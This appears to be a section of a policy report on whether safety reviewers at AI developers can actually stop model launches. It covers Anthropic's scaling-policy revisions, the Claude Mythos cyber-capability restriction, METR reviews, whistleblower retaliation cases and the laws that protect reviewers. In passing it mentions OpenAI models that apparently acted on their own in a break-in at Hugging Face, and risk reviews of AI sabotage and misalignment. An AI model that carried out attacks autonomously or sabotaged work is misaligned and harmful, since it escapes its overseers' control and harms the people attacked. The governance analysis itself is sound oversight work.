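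The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one. If Anthropic could not protect the model from theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It would also pause training any model of similar or greater capability until its security was good enough.

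Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this sequence.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A required delay only in certain competitive situations |
| RSO acting alone | Could order full testing of a model, or limit further training of one just below a threshold | Neither power appears |
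| Stronger security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors' behaviour | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Built into the main commitments |
| Public account of overall risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

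Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that dramatically speeds up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in the more likely situation, where some rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it added a sentence in April 2026 to make that clear.

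### Whether a rewritten rule leaves the officer anything to enforce

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund describe another reason, which bears more directly on the RSO. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Removing these consequences should make it easier for the RSO to report a danger honestly.

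Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit this than leave in place a promise it would not follow.

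Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke commitments many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* treats the RSP as a failed experiment in which a company tried to bind itself.

The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to an employed safety officer. Under version 2.2, an RSO could refuse by citing an unmet security standard and a published rule against going ahead without it. The chief executive would have had to dispute the facts or ask the board to change the policy. Under version 3.4, the RSO still has broad discretion to judge a risk assessment or launch plan inadequate, even if the model has crossed no threshold. But a refusal now rests mostly on the officer's opinion, which a chief executive can reject in good faith.

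The RSO and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The chief executive therefore cannot formally rewrite the policy alone. But an RSO under pressure to approve a model could agree to propose a softer rule instead of breaking the existing one.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

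This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to release Opus 4.6. The company had already concluded that the model was below the threshold, and it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. A comprehensive rewrite would also have taken longer than two weeks. But a future RSO who wanted to insist on the written case could no longer cite the old threshold.

An earlier change was more innocent. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months because, the company said, the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason was sensible and the lapse trivial, but Anthropic can use the same procedure to remove a serious obstacle as easily as a badly chosen deadline.

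The law gives Anthropic little additional reason to follow the RSP. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP probably carries no fine in California, as with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The main deterrents would have to be reputational damage, resignations and the board.

### Reporting a breach

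An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it anonymously or by name. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the RSO, and Anthropic promised to create a route to the board for complaints about the RSO's conduct. Staff can now choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one possible recipient must be a board member.

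Anthropic promises to investigate reports of breaches promptly, record its findings and correct substantiated breaches. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a report from the board by dismissing it. If a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

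The policy protects people from retaliation for reporting. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It released a fuller policy on reporting and retaliation internally in February 2026 and published it in March. Staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation. These are company promises, separate from any protection under whistleblower laws.

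The channel is good for reporting a skipped procedure. An engineer who found that a team had launched a model without a required risk analysis would have a clear complaint. The channel is less useful to someone who thinks the chief executive and the RSO followed the correct procedure but made a bad decision. Version 3.0 also requires fewer delays, so fewer launches can violate the policy.

Anthropic's employees have another way to object to a judgement rather than a breach. At least 200 of them must receive each final Risk Report without redactions, so they can see whether the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026 the policy promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance, but Anthropic narrowed the group, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. With 200 informed employees, a bad decision is still hard to keep secret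 inside the company, so the chance of exposure (q in the first section) stays fairly high.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to put it on general sale. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to use it before attackers had anything similar. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

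Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software.

Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but kept some of the model's commercial value. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. These prices were five times those of Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. Anthropic also strengthened its ties with large customers and could keep using the model itself. Outsiders can't calculate what a general release would have earned,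 and part of the demand would have gone to Anthropic's other models anyway.

Holding the model back may therefore have cost Anthropic less than it appears, especially if the company lacked the computing power to offer such an expensive model to everyone. Still, an AI company that withholds its best model gives competitors a chance to catch up. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety.

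The decision to limit Claude Mythos is poor evidence of the RSO's power. Anthropic presented it as the company's own decision and did not name the person who made it. The RSP in force at the time had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had at least listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and proposed considering "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at them. Anthropic dropped that passage in February, then in April limited Mythos in almost exactly the way the passage had described.

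Anthropic's share filing describes a process that fits the Mythos decision better than the RSP does. According to Sharma, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, checks each model before release for skills that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay or restrict the model. This process can lead to a good decision, but no employee could have used the RSP to insist on one if the chief executive had wanted a general release.

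OpenAI had a written threshold for cyber capability, declared that Astra had reached it, and within weeks sold a restricted version to the public. Anthropic had no such threshold, yet it kept Claude Mythos from the public altogether. A developer evidently doesn't need a written rule to hold back a model, but a rule is useful when the people in charge would rather release the model.

The benefit of holding Mythos Preview back also depended on whether the defenders used the time to fix flaws. A reviewer who wins a delay for a purpose like this needs a way to check that the flaws are being fixed.

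### The same tests for Anthropic and OpenAI

The RSO's record is hard to compare with that of OpenAI's SSC because Anthropic has disclosed no refusals. In the closest known case, Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. The delay affected training rather than a launch, and it is unclear whether the RSO ordered it.

| Test | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's RSO |
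|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | The Foundation's board | The RSP does not specify |
| Does the reviewer work for management? | No | Yes, and Kaplan also led research |
| Who can override a refusal? | Not management; possibly the Foundation's full board | Possibly the chief executive; the board |
| What does an override cost? | Possible legal action by two attorneys general | Mainly reputation and staff |
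| Known stops of a launch | Two formal delays | None |

Kaplan is not known to have stopped a launch, and there are several possible reasons. He may have persuaded colleagues to fix problems before they sought his approval, and a good officer who did this would seldom need to refuse. He may have agreed with every launch because he shared the developers' view of it. Or he may have delayed some launches without Anthropic announcing it. Kolter's testimony about the SSC became public only because of a lawsuit, so Anthropic's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. But without a known case, outsiders have no reason to believe the RSO can block a release against the chief executive's wishes.

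### A stop from outside

On 12 June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. No Anthropic employee is known to have forced such a withdrawal. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

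Anthropic had already decided to release both models, and customers were using them. If a new model affects revenue of $37 million a day, as the first section assumes, 19 days would defer about $700 million. The real figure was probably lower, because that assumption uses the following quarter's larger revenue. An internal reviewer would have had to persuade the chief executive that a delay was worth deferring that much revenue. The department did not need to persuade anyone at the company, because Anthropic could not lawfully decide that D was larger than q × P and carry on.

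OpenAI went through a milder version of this when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A few weeks earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for giving officials early access to powerful models, and had explicitly created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products, so it would have had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

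A government order to halt a model is harder to override than a safety officer's decision, but it is not necessarily better judged. The government can act for trade or foreign policy reasons that have little to do with the hazards that concern a safety officer. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, so the public could not compare its standards with Anthropic's. The withdrawal gave the RSO no new authority. At most, an officer can now warn colleagues that a careless launch might lead to another government order.

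### METR's check on the August report

Outside reviewers have tested Anthropic's judgement more openly, but they have no power to stop anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the company's claims about automated research, which determine when the RSP's remaining promises to delay apply.

The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates it with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year would bring two such years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 so that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

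The public version of the August Risk Report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

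The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it confidently answered a question that the company considered open. Brinsa reports that METR suggested it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

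METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in the February 2026 report, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later agreed that the risk was low, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. But even a poorly supported finding of low risk would let the chief executive and the RSO proceed without the approval of the board and the Trust.

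Anthropic had some control over what the reviewers published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its larger study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the public learned that the reviewers disagreed with Anthropic but could not fully check who was right.

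The review of automated research came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed, so it could not have delayed their release. It could still influence the next decision. In a share filing at the start of that month, Anthropic had stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) responded that, on her reading of METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models.

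METR's findings, newer internal evidence, or lawyers' concern that investors could sue over a materially misleading share filing may have prompted the change. Within about three months of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged reaching a threshold that the report had described as narrowly unmet.

If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, the RSP now requires an outside review, but it doesn't necessarily require Anthropic to slow down. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that it has a clear lead, and it may not have strong evidence that every rival can contain the risk. If neither condition holds, an RSO who wants to delay the next model has no rule to cite. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. If that reading is right, the RSO would also be arguing against the company's commercial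 strategy.

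## Retaliation against people who object, and the laws that protect them

As a co-founder, Jared Kaplan could probably refuse a launch at Anthropic without ending his career. Most people who review aircraft or AI models have less security. They have a manager who scores their work, colleagues waiting for their approval, and often shares they would lose if they left. If they expect an objection to hurt their careers, working relationships or finances, some will approve things they have doubts about.

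Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for raising a concern or refusing to approve something. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but it is risky for the company because it gives the employee a definite event to sue over and less reason to stay quiet. Managers can retaliate less visibly by moving the objector to another project, leaving them out of meetings, marking down their performance or giving them extra duties that conflict with their safety reviews. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, because companies often reorganise and some people who raise safety concerns are also bad at parts of their job.

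A low performance score can hurt an employee later, often by reducing next year's bonus and share award, and it may count against them when the company chooses whom to lay off. Excluding a safety reviewer may not reduce their pay, but it can make the review ineffective, because the reviewer can't object to test results they never see.

### What a refusal can cost in shares

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. Someone who leaves early normally loses any shares that haven't vested.

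A hypothetical safety engineer earns $300,000 a year and joined with a grant of shares worth $4 million, which vests in four equal yearly instalments. After one year, $3 million has not vested. The engineer could find another job with the same salary and $500,000 of shares a year. The engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of being fired for refusing to approve the next model.

| | Share price unchanged | Share price doubles |
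|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares lost | $3 million | $6 million |
| Shares from the new employer over three years | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Net loss from dismissal | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Expected loss at a 20% chance | $300,000 | $900,000 |

The expected loss from refusing equals a year's salary if the share price stays the same and three years' salary if it doubles. Refusing therefore costs people the most at the companies whose models sell best.

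Owning shares also gives engineers a reason not to object, even if their managers would never retaliate. If a delay lowers the share price by 5%, an engineer with $4 million in shares loses $200,000. If the company's shares don't trade publicly, former employees may need its cooperation to sell, so the company can still pressure them after they leave.

### Engineers who objected at GE and Boeing

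Seven whistleblowers from the FAA and the aviation industry gave evidence for the Senate Commerce Committee's 2021 report. One of them, Richard Kucera, led part of GE Aviation's ODA unit and inspected engines on the FAA's behalf. He found 20 to 30 discrepancies in the GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X, which GE had to resolve before it could add the engine to its production approval. By his account, his supervisor then threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule. That supervisor was also the lead administrator of the ODA unit, which was supposed to be independent.

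In March 2021 GE put Kucera on a "coaching plan", in which it warned him that he could lose his job if his performance didn't improve. The plan also made him responsible for getting the inspections of another engine, the Catalyst, done on schedule, while he decided for the FAA whether that engine passed. Kucera filed an internal complaint, but his supervisor confirmed the new duty at a meeting in May. Kucera gave the committee the plan, which is good evidence of the warning, but the evidence that GE was punishing him for his inspections is mostly his own account. He had left GE by the time the committee published its report.

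Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, complained internally in 2009 about large sections of the 787 that came from suppliers. He had found that parts listed in the engineering plans for the wing were not always on the manufacturing list or on the wing itself. Boeing removed him from the 787 programme before the FAA approved the plane's production in August 2011, and gave him poor performance reviews. The FAA later confirmed his allegations about Boeing's oversight of suppliers and told the company to correct the problems. He still worked at Boeing in October 2021, when he filed another complaint with the FAA.

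Bickeboeller was right about the parts but was still removed from his position on the 787. Congress did not extend federal whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees until 2020, about nine years later. In December 2021, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the FAA to review each whistleblower's allegations.

In 2022, two Boeing unit members insisted that the company re-evaluate engineering work on the 777 and 787 to account for a new FAA advisory, according to their union, SPEEA (2024). This kind of advisory describes one accepted way to comply and is not binding, so Boeing's managers had an arguable case for leaving the work alone. The union claimed that the managers objected to the cost and to production delays, The Columbian reports. After six months the FAA backed the two engineers, and Boeing had to redo the analysis.

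The union says both engineers received identical negative evaluations at their next performance reviews. It also says their manager admitted giving the low ratings because managers on the two aircraft programmes, who had to resubmit their work, asked him to. Boeing would not revise the reviews, according to the union's statement, quoted by CNN (2024). One engineer quit and the other appealed.

Boeing said its investigators interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence for the allegations, Bloomberg News' *Boeing Retaliated Against Workers for Raising Concerns in 2022, Union Says* (2024) reports. Its internal report concluded that the reviews did not interfere with the engineers' work for the FAA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (2024).

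The union wanted that report for the appeal, and in April 2024 it filed a charge against Boeing with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between unions and employers. The docket, the NLRB's *The Boeing Company* (2024), lists the charge as a refusal to bargain. That August, the board approved the union's request to withdraw the charge and closed the case, so it never ruled on whether Boeing had retaliated. The manager's admission would be strong evidence, but the public has only the union's account of it. If the union is right, Boeing marked the two engineers down for stopping something, and other unit members would have learned from that.

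### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

After Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. The documents prove that the threat existed, but nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried it out. A former employee who believed the threat would stay quiet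 whether or not OpenAI acted on it.

In the hypothetical example, such an agreement would also have put the engineer's $1 million of vested shares at risk. It would have discouraged disclosures like those that exposed several early launches.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

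### Three dismissals with disputed reasons

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak protection against theft by foreign governments. He said he had checked the planning document for sensitive material, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

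OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. Both sides agree that he shared the document, and no court has examined why OpenAI treated that as grounds for dismissal. Breaking a confidentiality rule can be a fair reason to dismiss someone, but it can also be a pretext, because employees often share drafts and a company can choose when to enforce the rule.

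Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, which writes rules and safeguards for the use of its products. According to TechSpot, she told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she called the allegation "absolutely false", while OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The timing is consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's account, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

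In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in California. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Musk expected proper safety testing of the chatbot Grok, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba allegedly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

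Kim's lawyers argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, either by discriminating or by spreading weapons of mass destruction. This wording fits California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. The state's AI law took effect in January 2026, too late to cover a dismissal in September 2025.

### The laws compared

OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the text of the US aviation statute, known as AIR21. The Labor Department handles complaints under it. FindLaw reproduces the retaliation section of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no employee protections, so people there rely on the state's labour law. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.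 The main US federal proposal for AI is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, sponsored by Chuck Grassley.

| Law | Who is covered | Protected disclosures | Remedy | Penalty for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | Employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors | Alleged breaches of FAA rules or federal aviation safety law | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, costs | FAA fine if the company disobeys an order |
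| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious AI risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Lawsuit, injunction, attorney's fees | No fine in the retaliation section |
| New York labour law | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees | Up to $10,000, plus punitive damages in the worst cases |
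| EU directive | Workers, contractors, managers, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | Interim relief and compensation in national courts | Set by each country |
| Grassley's bill (not law) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No separate fine |

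The large fines in the AI laws are for offences other than retaliating against an employee who points out a problem. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under both AIR21 and SB 53, the employee only has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees when the employer had mixed motives. If Aschenbrenner could have brought such a claim and proved what he says OpenAI told him about the memo, the company would have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone.

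Under AIR21, an employee must file a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation. The FAA took an average of 335 days to close the allegations of undue pressure at Boeing that it had resolved by 2024, so a unit member who waited for the FAA's ruling before filing would usually have missed the deadline.

The EU directive deals best with subtle retaliation because it names negative performance assessments, transfers of duties and withheld promotions as forbidden forms of retaliation. AIR21 bans discrimination in pay and working conditions, which can cover the same acts, but the employee has to argue that it does.

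None of these remedies fits the hypothetical engineer very well. If the engineer spent six months without work and then won under Grassley's bill, the award for lost salary would be $300,000, twice the $150,000 lost, compared with a net loss of at least $1.5 million in shares. Reinstatement or compensatory damages could make up the difference, but the engineer might not want to return, and shares in a private company are hard to value in court.

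### Which employees California covers

SB 53 defines a covered employee by job duties, as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. The definition fits a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or someone who tests models for biological weapons capability. It probably excludes a product engineer who happens to discover the same danger, and it excludes contractors.

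*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025) also criticises the law's protections, but credits the law with requiring a secure channel for concerns and making companies tell staff about their rights. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Anthropic already had an anonymous reporting channel.

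The definition mostly covers people who review launches for catastrophic risk, so it suits this report's subject better than whistleblowing in general. The bigger obstacle for these reviewers is the limit on which dangers they may report. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Beiermeister's objection to adult content would not have qualified, nor would some testers' unease about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

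The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but, oddly, not one in which the model helps a human hacker who stays in charge. An employee who feared that criminals would use Astra to help with cyberattacks might therefore have to rely on the law's other ground, a breach of the Act, such as OpenAI breaking its published framework.

Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about US law as a whole. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models acted on their own, so the cyberattack part of California's definition might have applied, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect a disaster above the threshold. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the company was failing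 to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger.

By June 2026, the bill had been with a Senate committee for a year, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

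### Reporting a danger and refusing to approve

SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect people who provide information, but neither they nor the EU directive expressly protects someone who refuses to approve a launch.

AIR21 has the same gap, but it matters less there because a unit member who won't sign normally says which standard the design fails, and that explanation is itself information about an alleged violation. An AI reviewer could also try explaining a refusal. Suppose a member of OpenAI's SAG sends a manager a memo saying that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and refuses to recommend its release. In California, the memo would probably count as a protected disclosure, but the refusal would not. OpenAI could argue that it removed the member for holding up the group's work, or leadership could let the member's one-year term run out. The member would then have to show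 that the memo contributed to the decision.

Two general employment laws do mention refusal. California's law bars retaliation against an employee who reports conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, or who refuses to do something illegal, as Smith (2026) explains in a guide to the law. It applies to almost every employer in the state, and companies that break it face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). The reasonable-belief standard covers only reports, so an employee who refuses is protected only if the act is actually illegal.

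Few launches would be illegal. A release that broke the framework a developer had published under SB 53 could be, but OpenAI's leadership decides which remaining risks are acceptable, so a launch that its own reviewers oppose can still comply with the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have even weaker grounds for calling a launch illegal, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the company's legal compliance framework. A reviewer in California is therefore safer sending a written warning than silently withholding a signature.

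New York's labour law goes further by protecting workers who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. This protection comes closest to a right to refuse a dangerous launch, and it predates the state's first law on frontier AI. However, no court is known to have applied it to the release of a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters outside the state, in San Francisco.

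### The aviation ban on interference

Whistleblower laws compensate people after an employer has harmed them, but the aviation ban on interference applies while the unit member is still deciding whether to sign. The company is in breach as soon as it presses for the signature, even if the unit member hasn't reported a danger or lost anything. The FAA brings the case, so the unit member needs no lawyer. In 2025, the FAA proposed a penalty against Boeing partly for this kind of pressure.

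The ban also covers conflicting duties, which was Kucera's complaint about the Catalyst engine. No AI law has an equivalent. An executive can tell a safety reviewer that the launch date is fixed and ask for approval by Friday. If the reviewer gives in, the reviewer has no retaliation to report.

The ban on interference works less well once the unit member has decided. The 2020 Act defines interference as conflicting duties or as blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats, intended to influence an approver's work. A poor performance review months later may not meet that definition, and Boeing's investigators concluded that the two engineers' reviews did not. Unit members can also complain under AIR21, so they have some protection both before and after a decision. An AI reviewer in California has protection only after a decision, and only for what they reported.

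Bills now before Congress could narrow the gap indirectly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Launching without approval would be illegal, so California's general law should protect an employee who refused to take part. That protection would not cover a safety officer who still objected after the government had approved the model.

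## What separates a working veto from a symbolic one

A law against retaliation protects a reviewer's job but not their decision. If an executive can approve the launch anyway, even a secure and outspoken reviewer has only a symbolic veto. The table below applies the first section's five questions to the reviewers at Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the forum that approves model releases at Google DeepMind.

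| Reviewer | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss them? | Whom do they report to? | Who can override them, and is there a record? | Cost of an override | Known stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit members | Boeing, though the FAA approves new members | Supervisors inside the unit, at least on paper | Not Boeing's managers alone, but a colleague may sign instead and FAA managers may side with Boeing | FAA fines, loss of delegated powers | Individual refusals, no published total |
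| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive; OpenAI records the group's reasoning | No fixed penalty | None attributed to the group |
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Not management; possibly the Foundation's full board | Possible legal action by two attorneys general | Two formal delays by May 2026, models undisclosed |
| Anthropic's RSO | The RSP does not specify | The RSP does not specify; decides jointly with the chief executive | Possibly the chief executive; the board, which normally learns of decisions afterwards | Mainly reputation and staff | None known |
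| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | The framework does not specify | The framework does not specify | The framework does not specify | Possibly a fine in California | None known |

Google DeepMind's written policy looks strong. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that has reached a danger threshold to go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That function may be the Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases," according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

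But the framework's governance section is a single paragraph that mentions safety reviews and escalation procedures without naming anyone. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, notes that Google doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. A forum led by the people who built the model would be a very different check from an independent one.

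However, Google may have more to lose from breaking its rules. According to the commentary, it doesn't appear to have written a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. If Google's main framework also serves as its legal one, the company could be fined in California for launching without the required approval, whereas OpenAI probably wouldn't be fined for breaking a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework.

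METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists published frameworks from Microsoft, Meta and xAI. A company can publish a framework without giving anyone the power to stop a launch, as OpenAI did with its advisory SAG. The record at Microsoft and xAI is not reassuring. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for its joint safety board, and a former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that a co-founder rejected his safeguards and fired him.

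Safety rankings don't show whether a veto works either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, partly for its governance, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer is not known to have stopped a launch.

### What a count of stops can prove

Suppose a working veto stops one launch in ten. A symbolic one stops one in a hundred, because even a powerless reviewer sometimes persuades the boss. The chance that 20 launches go by without a stop is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, with a working veto and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, with a symbolic one. Such a record is therefore evidence for a symbolic veto, by about 6.7 to 1.

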